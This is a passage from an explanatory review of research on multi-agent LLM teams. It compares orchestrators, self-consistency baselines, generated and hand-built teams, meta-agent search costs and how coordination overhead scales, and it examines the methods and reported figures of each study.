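The bids also determine how credit is divided. An agent that wins with a bid of b keeps a share 1 − b of the value that reaches it and passes the share b to the agent that acted before it. A higher bid therefore makes an agent more likely to act but leaves it a smaller share of the value.

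One of the tests is to make an iron pickaxe in the video game Minecraft, with agents called Logger, Miner and Smith. Suppose they act once each, in that order, with bids of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8, and the finished pickaxe earns a reward of 10:

- Smith keeps 2 and passes 8 back to Miner.
- Miner keeps 4 and passes 4 back to Logger.
- Logger keeps 3. The last 1 has nobody to go to, so the program discards it.

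This gives Logger some credit for wood it gathered long before the pickaxe existed. To teach the agents when to bid, the program returns to a turn that two agents bid for, lets the runner-up act instead, and plays the game to the end. It then adjusts the winner's bidding towards whichever bid led to the better result. This comparison directly addresses which agent deserves the credit, but it requires an environment that the program can rewind, such as a game. It wouldn't work for a task like sending emails, which can't be undone.

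On new Minecraft worlds, the swarm earned an average reward of 41.5, compared with 20.3 for a single model with the same amount of training compute. On 50 research questions, it answered 21% correctly, compared with 9% for the single model. The swarm's three models have separate parameters, so it has three times the capacity of the single one. The extra capacity alone is unlikely to explain the result, because three agents trained to take turns in a fixed order reached only about 15 in Minecraft. When Xu and colleagues kept the bidding but divided the credit at random, the swarm reached about 31.

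The trained swarm can also grow without more training. In about 94% of worlds, it made a stone pickaxe at least once in three tries when it had four copies of each agent, up from 69% with one copy.

However, the swarm learns only which existing agent should act next. People chose the three roles and prepared training examples for each, so no model generates the agents. Only one agent acts at a time, so the swarm also lacks the speed of parallel work.

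### How well do today's models manage a swarm?

Gao and colleagues used SwarmBench, published in August 2026, to test ten models as orchestrators on eight tasks with 50 examples each. An orchestrator sees only part of the task and can't use tools or answer by itself, so it has to create sub-agents, which run on a shared set of cheaper models. The table shows the average over all eight tasks and the results for three of them: downloading the right files, finding the cause of a software failure, and wide search.

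| Orchestrator | Average | Batch download | Root cause | Wide search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 87.8 | 10.0 | 38.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.5 | 61.5 | 5.5 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.6 | 67.1 | 7.1 | 35.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.4 | 79.5 | 5.0 | 30.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 40.3 | 71.4 | 4.0 | 29.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.6 | 55.9 | 3.8 | 29.6 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 35.3 | 50.8 | 0.0 | 29.9 |
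| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.1 | 34.3 | 2.0 | 19.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 8.8 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 25.2 | 21.7 | 0.0 | 11.3 |

The most surprising result is Kimi K2.5's ninth place. It had been trained to create sub-agents for wide search, yet it came second to last on that task. It also ran the most sub-agents at once, but saved less time than Gemini 3 Flash did with a moderate number. Training with PARL therefore did not make Kimi K2.5 a good orchestrator in every setting. SwarmBench uses its own instructions, tools and sub-agents, so the model may have learned habits that work mainly in Moonshot's own system.

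An LLM judge also rated how well each orchestrator divided the work, wrote the assignments and combined the results. Combining results scored lowest overall, and weaker models had particular trouble with it. This makes sense for batch download, where the environment contains drafts, duplicates and outdated copies with names similar to the right files. Even if every sub-agent returns something plausible, the orchestrator has to make sure the final set is correct. Weaker orchestrators also repeated work and had more exchanges with their sub-agents, so they sometimes cost more and still scored lower.

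SwarmBench is better for comparing orchestrators than for deciding whether to use a swarm, because only the cheaper models worked alone and only Claude Haiku 4.5 worked both alone and as an orchestrator. Haiku scored higher as an orchestrator on six tasks, but did better alone on batch download and root-cause analysis.

Gao and colleagues also tried improving orchestrators without training them. A model reads the records of earlier runs and writes three kinds of notes for the orchestrator: general workflows, practical tips, and descriptions of each sub-agent model's strengths and weaknesses. With these notes in its prompt, GPT-5.4's score as orchestrator rose from 10.0 to 16.4 on root-cause analysis and from 48.2 to 54.7 on writing long surveys, but barely changed on reading many documents. The same notes helped four other orchestrators in 14 of 16 tests.

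The notes came from runs on SwarmBench, so they may help less on unfamiliar tasks. Removing the descriptions of the sub-agent models reduced performance the most, which suggests that even a strong orchestrator needs them to match models to jobs.

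## Does a generated team do better than one agent or a hand-built team?

In most comparisons so far, the generated team used many times more tokens than the single agent it beat. To show that the team itself helped, a test has to give both sides the same model and token budget, and the single agent has to use that budget effectively.

The simplest way for one model to use a bigger budget is self-consistency, which means taking the majority answer from several attempts. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, the majority of five independent attempts is right about 68% of the time, with no roles, messages or orchestrator. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same vote lowers its accuracy to about 32%. Real gains are often smaller because a model tends to repeat its misconceptions, so its attempts aren't independent.

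A team whose members all run on the same model gets several tries at each question. If it can't beat sampling that model five times and voting on the answer, its roles and conversations have probably added nothing. Voting needs answers that a program can compare, such as a number or a letter, so it works poorly for long reports, where no two samples match.

### Six systems against five samples

In June 2026, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, compared self-consistency with six systems that design or configure teams automatically:

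- DyLAN has four agents discuss a question for up to three rounds and ranks them to decide which ones continue. For this test, GPT-5 wrote three expert roles per benchmark.
- MAS-Zero designs new teams for each question over five rounds. A verifier then picks one of nine candidate answers.
- ADAS searches for a good system by writing and testing code, as described earlier.
- AFlow also searches through code, using a tree of variations on earlier designs.
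- The supernet by Zhang, Niu and colleagues picks an arrangement for each question.
- MAS-Orchestra uses an orchestrator trained with reinforcement learning, which chooses among four ready-made methods.

The table shows results for GPT-5, with the total cost of each run in brackets. The last column includes only the best of the six systems on each benchmark. This overstates how well these systems do, because a user couldn't have known in advance which one to pick.

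| Benchmark | One answer | Self-consistency | Best of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 87.1% ($7) | 87.4% ($46) | 87.0% ($39), supernet |
| HLE-Maths (very hard mathematics) | 29.9% ($34) | 33.9% ($116) | 38.2% ($1,288), MAS-Zero |
| SWE-Bench Lite (software bugs) | 43.9% ($15) | 57.1% ($286) | 56.0% ($227), DyLAN |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) | 83.3% ($13) | 83.9% ($67) | 81.6% ($126), supernet |

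Even the best system beat self-consistency on only one of the four benchmarks, and the weaker ones did much worse. On SWE-Bench Lite, ADAS solved 27.2% of the problems, far fewer than GPT-5 solved with a single answer. On BrowseComp-Plus, self-consistency came first with all four models in the study (GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B).

In Jwalapuram and colleagues' results, some teams did better than self-consistency. On GPQA-Diamond, DyLAN beat it by about four points with both GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and cost less. On HLE-Maths with GPT-5, five of the six systems scored higher than self-consistency. The teams cost from about a fifth as much as self-consistency to about thirty times as much. These results don't quite fit the paper's description of self-consistency as consistently better and the teams as up to ten times as expensive.

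The budgets were not equal, so a win by a team that spent more proves little, though a loss by such a team is strong evidence against it. MAS-Zero led by 4.3 points on HLE-Maths but cost eleven times as much as self-consistency, and a vote among 50 samples might have done as well. MAS-Orchestra's lead of 3.7 points on the same benchmark is harder to dismiss because it cost only 27% more. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the supernet led by 8.3 points at almost the same cost, although that was a single run of 168 problems.

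The reporting also favors the baseline. According to a note with the results, its figures are the best scores observed across the entries for the different systems. For its costs, five samples should be about five times as expensive as one, but the ratio varies from three to nineteen.

### A task designed for a team

Perhaps these benchmarks don't suit teams. To test this, Jwalapuram and colleagues created 588 finance problems, following Anthropic's January 2026 guidance, *Building multi-agent systems*. By their account, it recommends teams for work that benefits from parallel agents, specialists or separate contexts.

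Each problem contains 30 days of share prices and the trades of two to six investors. In one example, George has made $957 on his completed trades. He has also sold 64 Nvidia shares at $184.84 each and still has to buy them. He can pay up to $189.67 per share and still make an overall profit of at least 1%, so the model has to find the days when the price was no higher than that. It then repeats the calculation for Kevin and Michael and names the investor with the earliest such day. The three calculations don't depend on each other, so three agents could do them at once.

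Jwalapuram and colleagues also hand-built a team for these problems. One agent reads the problem and records the investors' names, the profit target and the rule for choosing a winner. A Python program then starts a separate chain of agents for each investor, in which one agent extracts the relevant trades and prices and another does the arithmetic. The program compares the dates itself.

With GPT-5, self-consistency solved 57.0% of the problems. The best generated team, from MAS-Orchestra, solved about 63% at nearly twice the cost, while the hand-built team solved 96.5% and cost 16% more than self-consistency. With GPT-OSS-120B, the hand-built team raised the score from 26.1% to 36.1% at about a third of the cost. It hardly helped GPT-4o, which kept making retrieval and arithmetic mistakes.

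This is good evidence that a team can be worth having and that current generators can miss an obvious division of labour. But the same people designed the problems and the team, so they knew which steps led to the answer. The hand-built team also used ordinary code for the final comparison. A fairer baseline would be GPT-5 alone, with the same steps in its prompt and a Python tool.

The hand-built team probably did better because each agent had one small, exact job and the program always followed the correct order. Saving space in the context window is a less likely reason, because the researchers estimate that the average problem has about 4,300 tokens, which GPT-5 can easily read at once. Elsewhere, however, they describe the material as more than 50,000 tokens long.

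### What did the generated teams do?

Jwalapuram and colleagues then examined how the six systems reached their answers. DyLAN's agents all agreed immediately in about 70% of cases with GPT-4o and in over 90% with GPT-5, so they had little to discuss. Expert roles didn't help either. A team of four general assistants scored 54.4%, compared with 53.4% for the assistant and three experts. This result gives no reason to write expert roles, though the gap is too small to show that they do harm.

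Seven of the 14 final designs from AFlow's search used only self-consistency, sending the same prompt to the model three times and combining the answers. Four of those seven scored below the five-sample baseline.

ADAS did not improve steadily as it searched. Its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond often peaked early and then fell, so the best design may have been partly lucky. ADAS's developers also told Jwalapuram and colleagues that, in the original experiments on visual puzzles, they had tested every design on the final test questions and reported the best result. This makes the search look better than it is, because the top score among many designs includes some luck.

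MAS-Zero's verifier rarely chose the teams that the system had designed. With GPT-4o, it chose the first candidate, a plain answer, more than 45% of the time, and the five designed teams combined less than 15% of the time. Jwalapuram and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards whatever comes first in the prompt. That is plausible, but the verifier may also have chosen the first of several candidates that gave the same answer, which would do no harm. Shuffling the candidates would help to separate the two explanations.

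Their criticism that the supernet collapsed on BrowseComp-Plus seems unfair. The supernet learned to use a single direct call for most of its work, but a single answer from GPT-5 scored within a point of five samples on that benchmark, so making fewer calls was reasonable.

### When does a search for a better agent pay off?

The costs in these tests include the search for a design, which a company would pay for once and could spread over many questions. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, asked how many questions it takes to recover that cost. Following the ADAS set-up, they had a GPT-4o meta-agent write 30 designs per run, starting from seven hand-built ones such as majority voting and debate. The designs ran on GPT-3.5.

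They also showed the meta-agent different material before each new design to check whether it learned from its earlier attempts. The table gives the score of each run's best design on new questions, averaged over three runs.

| Material shown to the meta-agent | Reading (DROP) | Mathematics (MGSM) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Science (GPQA) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search, best hand-built design | 64.8 | 38.4 | 62.8 | 30.0 | 49.0 |
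| All earlier designs, as in ADAS | 71.9 | 41.2 | 66.2 | 29.7 | 52.2 |
| Only the seven hand-built designs | 72.6 | 51.8 | 67.8 | 31.3 | 55.9 |
| The seven best designs so far | 73.2 | 53.5 | 65.8 | 28.5 | 55.2 |

Showing the meta-agent everything it had tried was worse than showing it none of its own work. El and colleagues recommend showing it only the best designs. This produced slightly better scores on the questions used for the search, but on new questions it was no better than ignoring the earlier designs. The meta-agent therefore improved on the hand-built designs mainly by making many attempts, with little sign that it learned from them.

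A search also produces many designs, and a system could in theory send each question to the design that handles it best. El and colleagues found little scope for this, because the designs tended to succeed on the same questions. They measured the overlap with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two designs solve the same questions and 0 when they solve none in common. This measure rises with accuracy even if the designs are unrelated, from an expected value of about 0.6 when each solves 60% of the questions to about 0.9 when each solves 90%. El and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report similar trends with a different measure.

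For at least 94% of the questions on average, at least one of the 90 designs found the answer. This is weak evidence for combining them, because on a four-option question, 90 random guesses would almost certainly include the right letter.

To work out when a search pays off, El and colleagues compared the cost per correct answer. Let C₀ be the cost of the search and n the number of questions. The designed agent costs c_d per question and answers a share a_d correctly, while the hand-built agent costs c_h and answers a share a_h correctly. The designed agent becomes cheaper per correct answer when

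n > C₀ / ( (a_d / a_h) · c_h − c_d )

The denominator is the saving per question. Its first term is the cost of getting as many correct answers from the hand-built agent as the designed agent gives per question, and its second term is the designed agent's cost per question.

Suppose the search costs $15 and the hand-built agent answers 60% of questions correctly at 1 cent each. These prices are invented, but they show how sensitive the result is.

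| Designed agent | Saving per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 66% correct, 1.00 cent | 0.10 cents | 15,000 |
| 66% correct, 1.05 cents | 0.05 cents | 30,000 |
| 63% correct, 1.00 cent | 0.05 cents | 30,000 |
| 66% correct, 1.10 cents | none | never |

In the experiments, the search recovered its cost on only two of the four benchmarks, DROP and MMLU. This took about 15,000 questions and happened only when the meta-agent ignored its earlier designs. In mathematics, the designed agents gave about 35% more correct answers than the hand-built one, but by the formula they must also have cost at least 35% more to run.

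In this calculation, the only loss from a wrong answer is the fee paid for it. That suits tasks where a program can check each answer, as El and colleagues point out. A hospital or bank might pay more per correct answer to get fewer wrong ones.

Systems like AutoAgents and MegaAgent design a new team for every task, so they can't spread the cost of a design over thousands of questions. But their designs are cheap, as MegaAgent's small planning costs showed. The team's results have to justify the cost of running it.

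### Searches too wide for one agent

The case for teams is strongest on tasks that a single agent struggles to finish. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes Claude's Research feature, in which a lead agent divides a search among sub-agents that work in parallel. A team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test.

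One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies among sub-agents and found the answer, while the single agent searched the companies one at a time and failed. Self-consistency wouldn't help much here, because voting among five incomplete lists wouldn't produce a complete one.

The 90.2% is presumably a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%. Anthropic doesn't give the underlying scores or report how a single agent performs with the same token budget. In its data, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a team about fifteen times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent.

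Anthropic found that the number of tokens used alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. It concludes that teams work mainly because they help to use enough tokens on a problem. Critics of multi-agent systems give much the same explanation, but they question whether a team uses those tokens any better than one agent would. A single agent may do worse on a broad search, because its context window fills up and it works on one thing at a time. Anthropic reports that running sub-agents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries.

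Anthropic also lists tasks that suit teams badly, such as those in which every agent needs the same context or the parts depend heavily on each other. It puts most programming in this group. Its lead agent was also not completely free to choose the size of the team. Early versions created 50 sub-agents for simple questions, so the developers added prompt rules that called for one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison and more than ten only for complex research.

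### Many attempts at one problem

Teams may also help when a problem has no known best answer and many possible approaches. A single agent tends to settle on one approach and spend hours on small improvements. *SWARMRESEARCH* (Virk, Edds and colleagues, July 2026) tried to prevent this with an orchestrator called the Shepherd. It gives each sub-agent the whole problem instead of a part, and decides which earlier solution, if any, each should start from. Some sub-agents start with an empty context so that previous work doesn't influence them.

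SwarmResearch beat EvoX, an evolutionary search, on 12 of 15 optimisation tasks, such as packing circles and scheduling database transactions, and tied on one, although the paper's text reports 13 wins. It beat CORAL, in which four agents share their findings without an orchestrator, on ten tasks and tied on two. Each system ran only once on each task. SwarmResearch and CORAL each had a budget of $50 per task, while EvoX spent $23.50 on average. None of the rivals in this comparison was a single agent.

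A smaller experiment by Virk and colleagues comes closer to an equal budget. Each condition allowed 60 attempts per task, each made by a sub-agent running on the same inexpensive model. In one condition, a fixed number of agents worked side by side for a fixed number of rounds and could see each other's solutions. In the other, an orchestrator decided where each new attempt should start. Averaged over three runs, the orchestrator beat the best of five fixed arrangements on four of five tasks. On scheduling, for example, it scored 4,049 compared with 3,775. The orchestrator added only 7.7% to the output tokens.

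However, the orchestrator ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than the one behind the sub-agents. Virk and colleagues say the cheaper model struggled as the orchestrator. Sonnet could only choose starting points, not write prompts or suggest ideas, but its better judgement may still explain part of the gain. The sub-agents also had no individual roles, so this result supports letting a model decide how to allocate attempts, but not having it invent experts.

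The only comparison with a single agent is a case study on speeding up a language model. After about 12 hours, a single agent had a program that was 1.80 times as fast as ordinary text generation, barely better than the 1.68 it started with. SwarmResearch reached 4.58 times. Its 23rd sub-agent, which started afresh, introduced processing several texts in one batch, which the single agent's program never did. Batching is a standard technique, so this was not a new discovery. SwarmResearch also had an additional 11 hours to analyse the problem beforehand, and its program lowered the model's accuracy from 65.8% to 60.6%, while the single agent's program left it unchanged.

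### Twenty turns to serve a bank customer

A tight limit on turns shows how much of a team's effort goes into coordination. *ABSTRAL* (Song, Yue and Pang, March 2026) used a meta-agent to design teams for a simulated bank. Each task allowed 20 turns and required the agents to follow the bank's rules exactly. The meta-agent kept its design advice in a plain-language document, which it revised after comparing successful and failed runs.

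The best team had six agents: one to route each request, four specialists and one to combine their results. Only about 26% of its turns, roughly five of the 20, included a tool call. The team spent the rest routing and handing over work. About 66% of tasks reached the limit before the team had completed every step. Song and colleagues report that the team gained on tasks where specialists could work in parallel and failed on long sequences, such as a credit application with four or more checks in order. This makes sense, but their results tables don't separate the two kinds of task.

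The team completed 66.0% of 94 new tasks. Song and colleagues compare this with a published score of 59.0% for GPT-4o alone on the full set of 134 tasks. The lead is six or seven tasks out of 94 and could easily be due to chance. Their own single agent completed 50%, but they ran it only on the 40 tasks used to develop the team.

They report 480 model calls for the search, which can't be the full count. The search ran 24 rounds of 20 tasks, so that would be only one call per task, but the teams had five or six agents and often used up 20 turns.

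### Do these results conflict?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of task. Self-consistency did best on questions that fit in one prompt and have a short answer, while teams did best on work that involved many separate sources or many possible approaches. The research questions in BrowseComp-Plus probably belong with the single-prompt questions. GPT-5 answered 83.3% of them in a single attempt for about five cents each, so it probably received the relevant documents in its prompt instead of having to search for them. Jwalapuram and colleagues say their findings apply mainly to reasoning-heavy work and that they did not test a wide range of tools.

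The studies also used different models. El and colleagues' designs ran on GPT-3.5, which was already old when they published their results in October 2025. A stronger model could help a team by writing better briefs, and HLE-Maths offers some support for this, since the clearest gains there came with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a stronger model also needs less help from a team. It's hard to say which effect is larger on long tasks, because the negative studies didn't test long tasks.

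The studies agree more on which parts of a team matter. Expert roles made no measurable difference in DyLAN, and SwarmResearch did well with sub-agents that had almost identical instructions. The gains came from separate contexts, parallel work and a sensible division of the job. Inventing job titles for agents therefore probably helps less than dividing the work well.

### Do trained orchestrators escape the criticism?

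MAS-Orchestra is the only one of Jwalapuram and colleagues' six systems with an orchestrator trained by reinforcement learning. With GPT-5, it beat self-consistency on HLE-Maths and the finance problems but lost on the other three benchmarks, including by 15 points on SWE-Bench Lite. It hadn't learned to match its method to the task. It could choose a single answer, self-consistency, self-criticism or debate, but it almost always chose self-criticism or debate. It even chose debate more often for GPQA-Diamond than for the much harder HLE-Maths.

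We can't infer much from that failure about Kimi's swarm, whose orchestrator learned to divide wide searches among sub-agents with tools. Kimi's swarm and MetaAgent-X both beat single agents in their developers' tests, but neither comparison used equal token budgets. Trained orchestrators are therefore still open to the criticism, and most have not been properly tested against it.

### Which comparison is missing?

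Jwalapuram and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela that, according to its title, found that single agents outperform teams on multi-step reasoning when both have the same thinking-token budget. None of the studies above makes this comparison on the long searches and projects where teams look most useful.

Such a test would run one current model on the same tasks in four arrangements: a single agent that summarises or discards old material when its context fills up, several independent agents whose results a program merges, a hand-built team, and a generated team. Each arrangement would get the same number of tokens, including those spent on design and orchestration, and the comparison would be repeated at several token budgets. The test should also record the time taken, since a team that is no more accurate may still be worth using if it finishes in a tenth of the time.

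The hand-built team should come from people who haven't seen the test problems, but on the finance dataset the builders knew every step in advance. Generated teams are meant for tasks that nobody has prepared for, so their results on such tasks should be compared with those of a team that a person could put together in an hour.

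## What happens as the number of agents grows?

Many of the teams in those comparisons had fewer than ten agents. A larger team can do more at once, but more agents may need to communicate with each other, and some parts of a job can't be split among agents.

### The arithmetic of large teams

If every agent in a team of n can message every other, there are n(n − 1)/2 possible channels. In a tree, where each agent except the top one has a single superior and messages pass only between superiors and their direct subordinates, there are n − 1. A team of 10 agents therefore has 45 channels when fully connected and 9 in a tree, while a team of 600 has 179,700 and 599.

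Real systems often fall in between. MegaAgent, for example, let members of a group write to each other as well as to their admin. If each admin in its hierarchy had 24 subordinates, 601 agents would form 25 overlapping groups of 25. Each group would have 300 possible channels, for a total of 7,500, about 4% of what the same agents would have without groups. These are counts of pairs that could exchange messages, not of messages sent.

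Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, deals with the work that can't be shared. If a share s of a job has to happen one step at a time, n agents can speed up the whole job by at most

speed-up = 1 / ( s + (1 − s)/n )

In a team of agents, planning the work and merging the results usually belong to this serial share.

| Agents | Channels, all to all | Channels, tree | Speed-up, 1% serial | Speed-up, 10% serial | Speed-up, 25% serial |
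|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 3.9 |
| 600 | 179,700 | 599 | 85.8 | 9.9 | 4.0 |

Suppose a job takes one agent ten hours, including one hour of planning and merging. A hundred agents could finish it in about 65 minutes, and adding 500 more would only cut that to about 61 minutes.

Even this is optimistic, because the serial share is fixed in the law, but merging tends to take longer as more agents hand in work. Suppose the one serial hour is all planning, and a single agent then needs one minute to merge each agent's contribution. Ten agents would take 124 minutes. The fastest team would have 23 agents and take about 106 minutes. With 600 agents the job would take 11 hours, longer than one agent working alone. Arranging the agents in a tree can reduce this problem if the head of each group merges that group's work before passing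 it up.

The law concerns only speed, so 60 attempts at a hard problem may still find a better answer than one, as in SwarmResearch.

### Five arrangements on six benchmarks

The broadest measurements come from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. In the paper's 2026 revision, they tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five arrangements of agents on six benchmarks. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. The researchers chose the arrangements and the number of agents themselves, but coordination overhead should be similar in generated teams.

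The arrangements were:

- a single agent
- independent agents, whose answers the system joins together without comparing them
- a centralised team, in which an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results
- a decentralised team, in which all the agents debate with each other
- a hybrid team, with an orchestrator and some direct messages between the other agents

The table gives averages over all six benchmarks. A turn is one step of reasoning and response, and overhead is the number of extra turns compared with a single agent.

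| Arrangement | Success | Turns | Overhead | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 |

On average, the teams took many more turns than a single agent and did about as well or worse. Kim and colleagues say they gave every arrangement the same budget of about 4,800 tokens per trial. But they also report that a single agent achieved five times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as a hybrid team. Since the two had nearly the same success rate, the hybrid team must have used almost five times as many tokens. If so, the comparison favored the teams.

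The last column estimates, from the records of the runs, how much extra work coordination failures caused. The 17.2 for independent agents therefore doesn't mean that they made 17 times as many mistakes. They failed on 63.0% of tasks and the single agent on 53.4%, which is 1.18 times as often. The measure is odd for agents that don't coordinate, and elsewhere the paper reports their rate of coordination failures as 0%. Still, the figures suggest that a team wastes less work when an agent checks the results before they are combined.

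The averages also hide large differences between tasks.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1%, centralised |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) | 31.8% | 34.7%, decentralised |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4%, decentralised |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid |
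| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid |

The financial questions divide well because one agent can read news about regulation while another reads company filings and a third looks at a firm's operations. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks onto the grid and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the recipe was available instantly and every agent could already see the inventory. The agents spent effort on messages about a division of work that the task didn't require.

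### How fast do the turns multiply?

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula for the number of turns T that a team of n agents takes:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

In a large team, doubling the number of agents would more than triple the number of turns. The formula gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. Kim and colleagues conclude that, under a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once a team has more than three or four members.

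The formula fits the data closely, with an R² of 0.974, meaning that it accounts for 97.4% of the variation in results. But the fit uses averages for each arrangement, and the main experiment had at most four agents. The fit can't easily separate the effect of adding agents from that of using an arrangement in which agents exchange more messages.

The formula also gives implausible results for large hierarchies. For MegaAgent's 590 agents, it predicts about 163,000 turns, or 276 per agent. Those agents wrote only about 650 tokens each, which would be two or three tokens per turn. The formula evidently doesn't fit a tree in which most agents read one document and send one report.

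Kim and colleagues tested larger teams only in a side experiment, which used two Gemini models and teams of three, five, seven and nine agents. Teams using the weaker model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven agents and worse with nine. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the decentralised team peaked earlier, and the centralised one gained little beyond five agents. These results support the idea of a best team size, but they don't fit a general ceiling of three or four agents.

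### Can a formula predict which arrangement is best?

The paper's most ambitious claim is that a formula can predict a team's performance from the strength of the model, the number of tools and agents, the success rate of a single agent, and measures of coordination such as overhead. Kim and colleagues cross-validated the formula by fitting it to some configurations and testing it on the others. The R² was 0.373, so the formula accounted for a little over a third of the variation in performance.

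Most of that comes from the model's strength, the number of tools and the number of agents, which one would know without studying coordination. A simpler formula with only those three reached 0.360. The full formula also has the highest AIC of the four that Kim and colleagues compared. AIC penalises extra parameters, and lower values are better, so the full formula is the worst of the four by this measure, although the paper states that it is the best.

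Twelve of the full formula's 19 coefficients can't be distinguished from zero, including those for the separate effects of the number of agents, overhead, message density, redundancy, efficiency and error amplification. The formula is therefore not a reliable way to work out what one more agent would add. These factors may still have an effect, since several of them also appear in combination with other factors.

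An earlier version of the paper covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks and reported stronger results:

| | Earlier version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validated R² | 0.513 | 0.373 |
| Penalty for inefficiency on tasks with many tools | −0.330 | −0.096 |
| Effect of a strong single agent on the value of a team | −0.408 | −0.236 |

The revised figures are more credible because they cover more kinds of task. Kim and colleagues also tried a different measure of the models' strength, which raised R² to 0.413. In both versions, they report that the formula picks the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. Picking the best arrangement is easier than predicting the score, and the 87% applies to benchmarks already used to fit the formula. When they left out a whole benchmark, they had trouble predicting success rates on it.

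Kim and colleagues put most emphasis on the finding in the last row of the table, that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. They call this capability saturation. Their article *Capable Language Models Can Outgrow the Benefits of Collaboration* was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in July 2026.

The idea is plausible, because a strong agent leaves less to improve, and it fits the results on the financial questions and PlanCraft. It fits WorkBench less well, because the single agent there scored far above 45% and the decentralised team still did slightly better. The statistical support is also weaker than the paper suggests. When Kim and colleagues accounted for the similarity between results on the same benchmark, the coefficient that measures saturation was no longer clearly different from zero. The coefficient they cite as confirmation shows only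 that teams do better on tasks where a single agent does better.

### Eight agents for a web application?

Frederick Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a software project can slow it down. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) tests whether something similar happens with agents.

Wu and colleagues had teams of agents develop eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system. They varied only the number of agents, in ten steps from 1 to 32, and kept the same model, prompts and roles (product manager, architect, engineer and project manager). For each team size, they divided the total number of tokens by the number of agents.

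Tokens per agent fell at first, reached a minimum at about eight agents for seven of the applications and six agents for the other, and then rose. Wu and colleagues call this minimum the optimal size.

That name is misleading. If one agent uses 10,000 tokens and eight agents use 40,000 between them, tokens per agent fall by half, but the user pays four times as much. In the experiment, the total rose with every increase in team size, so a single agent was cheapest. This part of the study didn't measure whether larger teams finished sooner or wrote better software, which one would also need to know to find the best size.

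The right-hand side of the curve, where tokens per agent rise, is more informative. There, total token use grows faster than the team, so each additional agent adds more tokens than the previous average per agent. Growing coordination would have this effect, but the token counts include both messages and ordinary work, so the study can't show how much of the increase came from coordination.

Wu and colleagues then proposed an arrangement based on Brooks's "surgical team", in which a coordinator assigns work to specialists who mostly don't talk to each other, so the number of communication channels grows in proportion to the team's size. On five applications, this team completed 84% of the required functions and MetaGPT completed 51%, but the team used four times as many tokens and took almost six times as long. In a comparison with Claude Code, the single-agent baseline, the team completed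 85.7% and Claude Code 82.0%, but the team took about a third longer. The two appear to have used the same number of tokens, but one of the five entries lists Claude Code as producing 1,070 lines of code from 1,174 tokens, which can't be right.

These tests compare finished systems, each at one size. Wu and colleagues never enlarged the surgical team, so they haven't shown that this structure lets a team grow beyond eight agents without the rise in cost.

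### A thousand agents in a network

MacNet, the 2024 system behind Qian's paper on collaboration among more than a thousand agents, had a more hopeful result. It connected agents in a network without loops, in which each agent passes its work on to others. As the network grew, performance followed a logistic curve, rising slowly, then quickly, and then levelling off, so additional agents eventually stopped helping.

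Kim and colleagues suggest that earlier results looked better because most tests of teams used tasks that a model can answer without acting on anything, such as writing a short function. On these tasks, extra agents can correct each other's answers, and the task doesn't change while they do. When agents have to act over many steps, each one sees different things, and an early mistake affects everything that follows. Kim and colleagues also cite other researchers who found no universal pattern in how performance changes with team size.

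### Cursor's browser

None of these experiments gave a large team a job big enough to keep it busy. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, did so in January 2026 when it had agents write a web browser from scratch. Wilson Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents worked for nearly a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. Cursor told Fortune (2026) that newer models can stay coherent for much longer than those in earlier swarm experiments.

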